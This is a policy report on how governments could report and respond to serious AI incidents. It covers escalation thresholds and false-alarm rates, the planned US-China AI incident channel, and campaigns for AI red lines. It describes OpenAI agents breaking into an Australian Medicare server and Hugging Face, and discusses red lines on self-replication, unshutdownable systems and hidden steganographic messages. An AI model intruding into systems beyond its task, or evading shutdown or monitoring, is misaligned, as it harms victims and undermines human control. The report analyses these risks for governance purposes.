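Officials who looked for a pattern in July would have missed the Medicare break-in that happened about three weeks earlier, because OpenAI discovered it only in August. They would need to reopen old assessments when new evidence arrives, but Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure has no way to do this.

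The Medicare case also shows a gap in the eight questions. The damage was minor, had stopped and affected only Australia, so the question about borders would not have led to escalation. At most, officials would have sent an alert about a near miss. Yet an American company's agent had broken into an Australian government server, and Australia needed to know. The simplest remedy is a separate duty to tell the country where the victim is, however small the harm. This would resemble the nuclear convention, under which reporting depends on whether the effects reach another country.

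### How many false alarms are acceptable?

Suppose governments assess 1,000 AI incidents a year, and five need an international response. Their reporting rule catches 90% of those five and wrongly flags 5% of the other 995. In an average year, it produces 4.5 correct alerts and about 50 false ones. The rule is right about 95% of the time, but only about 8% of its alerts are real because serious incidents are so rare.

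A stricter or looser rule changes the balance:

| Rule | Serious incidents caught | Other incidents wrongly flagged | Alerts a year | Share that are real | Serious incidents missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.5% | 8 | 38% | 2 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 54 | 8% | 0.5 |
| Loose | 98% | 15% | 154 | 3% | 0.1 |

With the middle rule, an alert arrives about once a week. If three people need two days to check each one, that takes about 325 working days a year, or one and a half full-time jobs. If ten governments each repeat the check, it takes about fifteen jobs, and more than 90% of the work is checking false alarms. Someone must also be available at night and at weekends, and staffing a single desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs.

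These costs are small for a large government, but the loss of trust could be more serious. There is a 42% chance that the first ten alerts are all false. After ten false alerts, officials may no longer respond quickly, and a slow response to a real alert could be as bad as missing it.

A second check by a small expert team would help. Suppose the team reviews the 54 alerts, removes 90% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the real ones. About nine alerts a year would then go to senior officials, and nearly half would be real. But the check would add a delay and occasionally reject a real alert, so the system as a whole would now miss about three serious incidents every four years. These tradeoffs are a good reason to separate alerts from escalation, and to let alerts about stolen model weights or help with a biological weapon skip the second check.

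Whether 8% is too low depends on how serious the incident is. The middle rule produces about eleven false alarms for every real alert, so it is worth having if responding to one real incident prevents more harm than eleven false alarms cause. That is plausible for a stolen model that can help build weapons, but much less so for a leaked database.

Nobody yet knows the true rates for AI. The ten test cases can't be used to estimate them, because the researchers chose mostly striking incidents, and seven of the ten led to an alert or escalation. To estimate the false alarm rate, they would have to apply the same questions to a large random sample of ordinary incidents.

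### Why would anyone report?

Countries can suffer for reporting honestly. South Africa promptly reported the omicron coronavirus variant in November 2021, and many countries responded by restricting travel from southern Africa. A government that reported an AI incident might likewise see other countries ban its companies' products. It would be admitting that its oversight had failed, and it might show attackers a weakness they could still exploit. The company involved would risk lawsuits and lost customers.

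Confidentiality is the most obvious remedy. The first notice could describe what happened, who may be affected and how they can protect themselves, but leave out how the attack worked. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* suggests using a prearranged technical channel before publicly blaming anyone abroad. However, confidentiality is harder to keep as more governments join, and the victims eventually need the facts.

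No-fault reporting, as in aviation, removes some of the fear of punishment. Gomez and colleagues consider it essential for collecting enough near-miss reports to be statistically useful. An AI version could bar courts from using the report as evidence while still letting victims sue over the incident. No-fault reporting suits near misses best, because nobody has been harmed and there is less to sue over.

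The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. The paper followed a discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries.

Governments could also offer help to countries that report incidents. When they adopted the nuclear notification convention in 1986, they also adopted a convention on assistance after an accident. For AI, help might mean expert investigators or access to a foreign developer's logs. This would appeal to countries with few specialists of their own. It would matter least to the United States and China, which have the most expertise and whose reports other countries need most.

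A better way to influence large countries may be to make it harder for them to hide incidents by staying silent. The health regulations let the WHO act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them, as it did over Wuhan. An international AI body could similarly take reports from victims such as Hugging Face and question the governments of the main developers. A government could still refuse to answer, but it could no longer assume that nobody else knew about an incident.

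All of this requires governments to learn about incidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stronger American system, modelled on rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document. For example, the developer might claim that the model can't help someone without security training find and exploit software flaws. If an untrained user did this with the model's help, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, even if nobody had been attacked. The agency could coordinate containment, examine the model, and require other developers to fix the same weakness.

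This would produce much earlier warnings than a rule that waits for deaths or injuries. However, developers would write the claims themselves and would have a reason to keep them vague unless the agency could reject weak documents. The proposal also covers only publicly available models, so it would have missed the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such documents for internal models too. The plan also does not require the agency to tell other countries anything. A treaty could add that duty by requiring the agency to assess each report for escalation and to warn the victim's government in every case.

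## What have the United States and China agreed about AI incidents?

The United States and China, home to most frontier AI developers, have agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Each government has officially described the channel in a single sentence, and by early December 2026 neither appeared to have announced that it was in operation.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

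American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The subject came up again when Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI, according to Elmgren and Koh. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a narrower plan for a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected discussions within four to eight weeks. The leaders did not formalise the dialogue in Beijing, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

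On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said Washington had made a more specific proposal, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He also said he wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers. China's state news agency reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" (ABC News' *Bessent* (2026)). Four days later, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)).

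Xi's state visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September, and the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late that night. The Chinese government released its own summary the next day. Kelly and colleagues had written that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but they published a few hours before these announcements. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions:

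| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | Established | Agreed on |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | The two sides agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | The two sides agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

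Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, whereas researchers usually reserve it for AI far more capable than people. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but Beijing kept using "AI". The difference is probably harmless as long as American officials use the term as Trump does. If they adopted the researchers' meaning, hardly any incident so far would count as a "super intelligence" incident, and Beijing might expect warnings that Washington didn't think it had promised.

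The change from Bessent's proposal may matter more. Bessent had asked for a notification mechanism, which suggests that each side would warn the other, but the two governments announced a communication channel, which only gives them a way to do so. They also left out the condition that an incident must affect national security, so the channel could in principle cover more incidents.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary mentioned neither topic. The exchange on testing could also be rather one-sided, because the American framework for testing models before release is still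 secret. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that Bessent hoped to build the channel with China, so it was evidently unfinished at this point.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what that meant. This account comes from only one side, and neither country can keep or break guardrails that the two have not defined. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) therefore somewhat overstates the outcome by presenting it as an agreement. In Shenzhen, Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*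 (2026)).

Neither government appears to have announced that the November exchange took place. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the two leaders are expected to meet again, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

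### What neither government has explained

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert.

Staffing matters because the negotiators so far have mostly been economic officials, who would not normally investigate a computer attack. In Australia, OpenAI's emailed warning reached people who didn't know what to do with it.

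Bessent has said only that qualifying incidents should be "serious". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that it is unclear what information a notice would contain. Escalation criteria like those Gomez and colleagues proposed could help, but both governments would have to adopt the same ones.

Bessent also described each government warning the other about incidents involving *its own* models. That would not have worked during the first days of the Hugging Face break-in, because the US government would have had nothing to report until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. The channel would be more useful if either government could also ask whether the other country's models were involved in an incident.

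The duties of the government that receives a warning are the least discussed part. It might have to acknowledge the warning, search its own networks or ask its developers to check their logs. It might also have to promise not to exploit the weakness it has learned about. Without that promise, the sender has a good reason to leave out the technical details that would make the warning useful.

### Three designs on offer

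Researchers outside government have worked out much more detail than the two governments have published.

The earliest of the three designs is Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), which appeared about three weeks after the Geneva talks. It borrows from two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The first, in 1963, set up a direct line between their leaders, because the Cuban missile crisis had shown that ordinary diplomatic messages were dangerously slow. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled having to give messages to a telegraph courier and hope that he wouldn't stop along the way. In the second, in 1971, the two countries agreed to use the line for nuclear weapons accidents and to give warning of planned missile launches.

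Ruhl suggests either a new hotline for AI or an explicit agreement to discuss AI on existing ones. Either would cover both military and civilian systems. In one of Ruhl's examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the United States wants to tell China that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In another, China learns that an AI system built in a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The agreement could also require notice of major training runs and of new military AI systems before deployment. Those clauses would be much harder to agree on than an accident hotline, since each side would have to reveal its plans even when nothing had gone wrong.

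Elmgren and Koh, in provisional recommendations published in July 2026, propose something narrower. They argue that existing lines have four weaknesses:

- **Speed.** The military phone line between the two countries, called the Defense Telephone Link, needs 48 hours' notice before a call.
- **Expertise.** The people on existing lines can't necessarily judge how serious an AI incident is.
- **Protocols.** The governments have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents.
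- **Resilience.** Political quarrels have repeatedly put existing lines out of use.

Civilian agencies would run their channel. The US State Department could lead, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing institute. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator, or the regulator could lead. The State Department already runs the American end of a nuclear risk reduction centre, which has a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy. An AI version could also be led by a diplomat, with a deputy from CAISI.

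The channel would handle emergencies in which an AI system endangers life or property and that require an urgent, large-scale response. It would exclude gradual problems, such as a slow decline in a model's performance, and leave accusations, intelligence and wider policy disputes to other forums. Officials would also use it for routine exchanges between emergencies, so that staff get to know each other and can check that the equipment works.

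This threshold is high enough that the Medicare break-in would clearly not have met it. Even the Hugging Face case is debatable, because it involved a real intrusion but no obvious need for a large public response. The two countries could still use the channel to share such cases as routine information if both wanted to.

Godek and Elmgren want regular meetings as well as an emergency line. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two countries' armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, which the governments would introduce in phases. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing military channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, such as drones and ships.

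The last two designs, both of which Elmgren worked on, fit together well. The governments could use a dialogue to agree on the definitions that the channel needs and to review each alert afterwards. The September announcement has the same two parts, so they could adopt much of this work without renegotiating anything.

### Would anyone answer?

The record of crisis communication between the two countries is poor. They set up a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and added the Defense Telephone Link in 2008. Elmgren and Koh and Ruhl describe the best-known cases:

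| Event | Line | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Beijing-Washington hotline | American calls went unanswered |
| American and Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan Island, 2001 | Beijing-Washington hotline | Calls went unanswered |
| China's military feared an American attack, 2020 | Defense Telephone Link | America's top general reportedly called to reassure his counterpart |
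| Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, 2022 | Defense Telephone Link | China left it dormant and cancelled other military talks |
| A Chinese balloon crossed the United States, 2023 | Defense Telephone Link | China left it dormant |

Four failures in five cases probably makes the lines look less reliable than they are. Most crisis communications are classified, as Ruhl points out, and an unanswered call during a public crisis is more likely to make the news than a successful one.

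The Belgrade case is still a bad sign, because it closely resembles the situations an AI channel is for. The United States had done serious harm by accident and wanted to explain itself quickly, but could not get through. If an American AI agent disabled a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington would be in much the same position, and Beijing might again be too angry or too suspicious to talk.

Running the channel through civilian agencies would help in some crises. Many of the talks China cut off after Pelosi's visit were military, and a channel run by diplomats and technical staff might have survived. But the hotline that failed in 1999 and 2001 was not military, so civilian control is not enough by itself.

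Routine use seems a more promising remedy. If two offices exchange a written message every week, a missing reply is easy to notice, and staff can find out whether the cause was a technical fault or a political decision. A written warning also doesn't depend on a senior official taking a call. Staff can read it and start checking networks while their leaders decide whether to reply.

The maritime agreement also has a mixed record. The Hainan collision happened three years after the two countries signed it, and the maritime meetings were among the talks that China cancelled in 2022, though they resumed in 2024. A forum that sometimes stops for two years can still develop definitions and review old incidents, but it is too unreliable for emergencies. That is a good reason to keep the channel separate from the dialogue, so that a government can cancel a meeting in protest without also cutting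 off warnings.

### What each side wants and fears

Both governments want to avoid a dangerous misunderstanding, and both worry about models they can't control. Bessent's first idea, in May, was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and Xi has recently singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern, according to Elmgren and Koh.

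The dialogue does not commit either country to developing AI more slowly, and Bessent said their interests "will not always coincide", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). China objects to measures that could stop it catching up. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that Beijing sees America's "zero sum" approach to the competition as the main problem.

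Recent events have given both sides more reason for suspicion. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the alert system, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips.

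These suspicions affect even the easiest case for a channel, the theft of a frontier model's weights by criminals. If someone stole an American company's weights, American officials might well suspect China first, and would then hesitate to tell Beijing what was missing and how the thieves got in. If a Chinese developer admitted that its model had escaped control, Washington could use the admission to argue for even tighter chip limits.

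Elmgren and Koh would leave clearly hostile acts by states to other channels. That works once officials know who was responsible, but they often won't know in the first hours, when a warning is most useful. The governments would therefore need to agree that sending a notice neither accuses the other side nor clears it.

### Is the channel symbolic, or even risky?

Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, accepts that the channel would be easy to set up but doubts that the two governments will use it effectively. He told Lim and Kok that the plan leaves out private companies and will do little to reduce competition.

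The point about competition is correct, but the channel was never meant to solve that problem. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that the two sides don't need strategic trust to use it, only an acceptance that both are vulnerable. Designated contacts and an agreed way to classify incidents could help each side establish the facts early, when the danger of miscalculation is greatest. Regular contact between officials could also make the current stability last longer, Wang Zichen of another Beijing think tank told ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Trump and Xi get on well, but their friendship could end. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

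Harjani's point about companies is harder to answer. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in for about four weeks before it told Australia. If the server had been Chinese, even a perfect channel between Washington and Beijing would have been useless in those weeks unless OpenAI had told the American government, which no American law clearly required it to do. Elmgren and Koh admit that weak reporting at home could cause confusion, but think governments should start anyway, because setting up a channel takes time and costs little. They are probably right, since a channel would at least give officials in both countries a reason to ask their developers for better information.

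A more serious worry is that a channel could mislead people. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the countries have no shared criteria for when to send a notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. That mistake could also happen without a channel, and LaRoche himself cites the contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. His argument is mainly a reason to agree on definitions before the first emergency. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, which would also give the two sides some practice.

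But a channel creates a new risk that one government will mistake a truthful but incomplete answer for a lie. Suppose an unidentified AI agent disrupts a Chinese port, and Beijing asks Washington whether the agent is American. US officials check with the main developers, who know of nothing, and Washington truthfully replies that it has no sign of American involvement. Three weeks later, a developer searches its old logs and finds that the agent was its own. Beijing may decide that Washington lied, and believe its next answer less. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing that every reply must state what the sender has checked. Washington could then reply, for example, that it has asked six developers and that two have finished searching their logs. This would reassure Beijing less than a denial, but it would remain true even if a developer later found that the agent was its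 own.

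## Who has called for AI red lines, and have governments accepted any?

Red lines are meant to rule some things out in advance, whereas even a working US-China channel would only help governments talk about an accident. Scientists, companies, campaigners and UN officials have called for red lines since 2024, and governments have accepted a few. Nearly all of those restrict what people do with AI, and none of the main ones sets a level of ability that a model must not reach.

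### Four kinds of line

An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, distinguishes red lines on how people use AI from red lines on how AI systems behave. For example, a use line forbids a city from using an AI system to track people in the street. A behaviour line requires the developer to build a system that won't track people, even when watching the neighbours would help it carry out a user's request to guard a house.

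Red lines can also limit what a model is able to do, including when its safeguards fail (capability lines), or who may obtain it (access lines). A model that could design a pathogen but always refused to do so would cross a capability line without crossing a behaviour line, although campaigners often treat capability as part of behaviour.

| Kind | Example for biological weapons | Whom it restricts | When a breach becomes visible |
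|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Nobody may use AI to develop one | Users, and organisations that deploy the system | Usually afterwards, if a victim, insider or investigator notices |
| Behaviour | The model must refuse to help, whatever the user says | The developer | When a tester gets help from it, or someone reads the logs of real use |
| Capability | Nobody may release a model that could give expert help | The developer | Possibly before any harm, but only if someone tests the model well |
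| Access | Only vetted scientists may use the model | Whoever holds the weights or sells access | When the wrong person turns out to have it, which may be never |

A treaty would bind governments, which would then each have to impose the line on the people in the third column. A government can also set an access line on its own. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after an American export-control decision. The Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) told parliament that all users lost access, and confirmed that Europeans had no say in the decision and could not appeal it.

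### From Beijing to the Global Call

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety. The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted it, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, were among those who called for red lines. Their statement proposed restrictions on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human oversight. The statement was not binding, but it showed that prominent scientists from China and the West could agree on specific dangers.

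Twenty technology organisations went further at the Seoul summit two months later, promising to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Ministers at the summit signed a separate statement with a similar aim.

The condition about mitigation makes these thresholds weaker than red lines. A company may develop a model that exceeds its threshold if it believes its safeguards are good enough, and the company itself sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the safeguards. OpenAI makes a stricter promise in its safety framework, to "halt further development" of models above its critical level of cyber ability. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security standards, so OpenAI also decides when it ends.

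The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* aimed to move these decisions to governments. Three nonprofits organised it: The Future Society, the French AI safety centre CeSIA, and California's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed at first, and by mid-2026 over 300 had, along with more than 90 organisations. Signatories include former presidents of Colombia and Ireland, OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security, and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai. No government signed, since the call was addressed to governments.

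The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The campaign doesn't endorse any particular line, which probably made it easier to sign. Its organisers offer examples instead:

- **Uses:** giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, killing people without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, passing AI off as human, sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children, and mass persuasion by systems better at it than human experts.
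- **Behaviours:** uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication without permission, and systems that people can't shut down after losing control of them.

Several of the "behaviours" are really limits on capability or release. For example, a developer could break the first one by publishing a powerful hacking agent, even if the agent had never attacked anyone.

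The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop they held in the campaign's first six months, and they see this as potential convergence. The evidence is fairly weak, because people who attend a workshop on red lines have mostly read the same proposals.

Some later campaigns have called for much broader restrictions. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports that more than 60 organisations and experts have called for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI.

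### What happened to the 2026 deadline?

The organisers hoped that states would endorse the first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and that a UN dialogue in Geneva would refine them in July. They also hoped that, by the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would take up a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing countries would launch them. In early December, there was no international agreement on red lines and no sign that treaty negotiations had begun.

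Governments came closest to the organisers' plan in September, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the signatories wanted mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. This is close to a red line on capabilities, but crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting, and nobody has agreed on the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not signed.

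On 9 November, President Macron's office, the Élysée, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Governments, researchers and companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, one of the Global Call's organisers, complained that the text had no means of enforcement.

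Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to start discussing a framework for managing AI risks (allAfrica, 2026) and to finish it within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework would then be due in November 2027, almost a year after the campaign's deadline. The suggested starting point was agreed safety measures, testing and basic oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

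World leaders are already paying attention to AI, so the obstacle to red lines is something else. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines earlier that month (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

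American opposition matters more. The Global Call's organisers list Vice-President JD Vance among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails. But days after the campaign began, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Trump mentioned "minimum guardrails" after meeting Xi this November, but these are still undefined.

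### How would anyone measure a breach?

In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines in private at the Athens Roundtable in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, published in February 2026, summarises ideas that gained notable support but not full consensus.

The experts found a measurement problem in almost every area. Developers already use AI to help build better AI, so any limit on self-improvement would be somewhat arbitrary. A person may formally approve every military strike without really reviewing the machine's choice, and an inspector would struggle to tell the difference. On manipulation, participants could not agree on how much influence counts as "material". One suggestion was to compare what people achieve alone, what they achieve with AI, and what the AI achieves by itself.

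Some of the proposed lines would be extremely hard to enforce. Participants discussed banning any model capable of steganography (hiding messages in ordinary-looking output), but the same report describes such messages as nearly impossible to detect. A developer could therefore break the ban without knowing it, and a regulator could rarely prove that a model complied.

The OECD site's article suggests that officials could make a red line more precise by first describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. Self-replication is fairly easy to define, since copying a model is an identifiable act. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define. The article's tentative definition covers any action that leaves the system substantially more able to achieve goals in future, which could include renting more computing power for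 a task its user assigned.

Even with a perfectly defined red line, developers may be unable to show that they comply. The article puts the burden of proof on them and concedes that they probably can't meet it for many current language models. Testing alone isn't enough. To be 95% confident that a model breaks a line less than once in a million requests, a tester needs about three million requests without a breach. A model that broke the line once in a million requests and handled a billion requests a day would still cause 1,000 breaches a day. The real rate could be higher, because attackers search for requests that cause breaches.

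A strict behaviour line could therefore effectively ban most current frontier models. The article accepts this consequence and compares it to the rule for nuclear power, where an operator must demonstrate safety before starting a plant. Governments that want their companies to keep selling AI would probably choose a weaker standard, such as requiring reasonable precautions and a low measured failure rate.

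To enforce red lines, the Athens experts wanted independent testing before release and tamper-proof records of what developers had claimed about their models. They also suggested that regulators start by holding companies to their own safety frameworks. They broadly agreed that putting red lines into procurement rules, financing and existing regulation was more practical than waiting for a global treaty. This was a notably cautious conclusion for a Future Society event, since the organization had helped launch the call for an international agreement less than three months earlier.

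### What have governments accepted?

| Commitment | Who accepted it | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | 193 countries | Use: social scoring and mass surveillance | Not binding |
| EU AI Act | European Union | Use: a list of prohibited practices | Binding law |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Countries that join | Use: compatibility with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding treaty |
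| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Risk thresholds, still to be identified | Political statement |
| US-China nuclear statement, 2024 | The two presidents | Use: humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |

The nuclear statement is the only one of these that the United States and China, as rivals, made together. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it does not stop AI from warning of an attack, recommending targets or summarising intelligence for a president. The Global Call's organisers overstate its scope when they cite it as agreement that AI must not make other critical command-and-control decisions. The Athens experts worried that AI could shorten the time for a decision so much that human oversight would mean little, and a government could allow this without violating the statement.

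In September 2025, the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, urged UN members to sign a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons (WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes*, 2025). Guterres was still arguing for human control at the Security Council in November 2026 (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

The EU's list is much more concrete. It bans subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, indiscriminate biometric categorisation, and certain kinds of live biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The last ban is only partial, so even a binding red line can have exceptions.

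These lines were easier to accept than a capability line would be, mainly because they required giving up less. Neither president wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and each could keep the promise without checking on the other. European companies could give up social scoring and still build the most capable models they could. A limit on hacking ability would require a larger sacrifice, since the same skill helps defenders repair software and gives intelligence agencies an advantage. The United States and China would also give up the most, because their companies build the leading models.

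Red lines on uses also take less science to enforce. A court can decide from contracts and witnesses whether a city ran a social scoring scheme, without measuring what the software could have done. Governments would have to agree on a common test before they could enforce a red line on capabilities.

### Could red lines backfire?

Critics can object that vague red lines invite loopholes. The Athens participants expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough. Case studies and lists of examples would leave less room for such claims. In the EU, courts can settle what remains unclear, but rival states have no court that both would obey. Any red line they agree on therefore needs to be clearer from the start, which favours identifiable acts, such as copying a model, over ideas such as power-seeking.

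Precise lines, by contrast, go out of date, as compute thresholds and fixed tests do. A treaty could state the prohibited outcome permanently and put the numbers in an annex that experts revise every year. This would help, but any country able to block a revision could keep an obsolete limit in force.

Governments and companies can also treat a red line as permission for everything short of it. If governments banned models that succeed at a dangerous task in 50% of runs, a company could advertise a model that succeeds in 45% as compliant. Similarly, a government could treat the nuclear statement as approval for automating every step before the final decision. Drafters could add that the line authorises nothing and that stricter laws still apply. They could also attach duties to lower levels of risk, as Shanghai AI Lab does with its yellow zone. The objection is strongest when a new line replaces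 a stricter rule or makes the public stop asking for one. It is weaker where there was no rule before, because even a weak line forbids something.

The hardest problem is deciding how to respond to a breach. If governments had agreed in 2025 that no AI agent may break into another organisation's computers, OpenAI's agents would have crossed that line at the Medicare portal in June 2026 and at Hugging Face in July. Governments would then have had to punish a company severely for accidents that did limited damage, or do nothing. Doing nothing would have taught every developer that the line was optional and made other red lines look less credible too.

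They could avoid that choice by setting proportionate consequences in advance. The developer might have to suspend the system involved, let outsiders examine it and share the findings with the victim's government, with heavier penalties for concealment or repeated breaches. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That would make such consequences workable for companies under a government's jurisdiction. A government that had ordered the prohibited work would have little reason to stop it, and other countries would have to decide how to respond.

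## What could a cyber red line forbid?

Governments agreed on limits for cyber operations long before AI agents could carry them out. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, wrote eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave online, and the UN General Assembly called on all its members to follow them. That year, the United States and China also promised not to steal each other's commercial secrets. Both agreements have a mixed record, and the proposed limits on AI would have many of the same problems.

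### Have states kept the promises of 2015?

The best-known of the eleven norms protects critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Under it, a state should not conduct or knowingly support a cyber operation that breaches its legal obligations and intentionally damages such infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. Under other norms, states should not harm each other's computer emergency teams or knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, and they should help when another country's infrastructure is under attack.

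The infrastructure norm failed almost at once. In December 2015, the month the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and several others, and Russia denied involvement. In 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of American infrastructure operators, in some cases at least five years earlier, so they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied this. Even if the accusation is true, the hackers may not have broken the norm, because they had not yet damaged anything.

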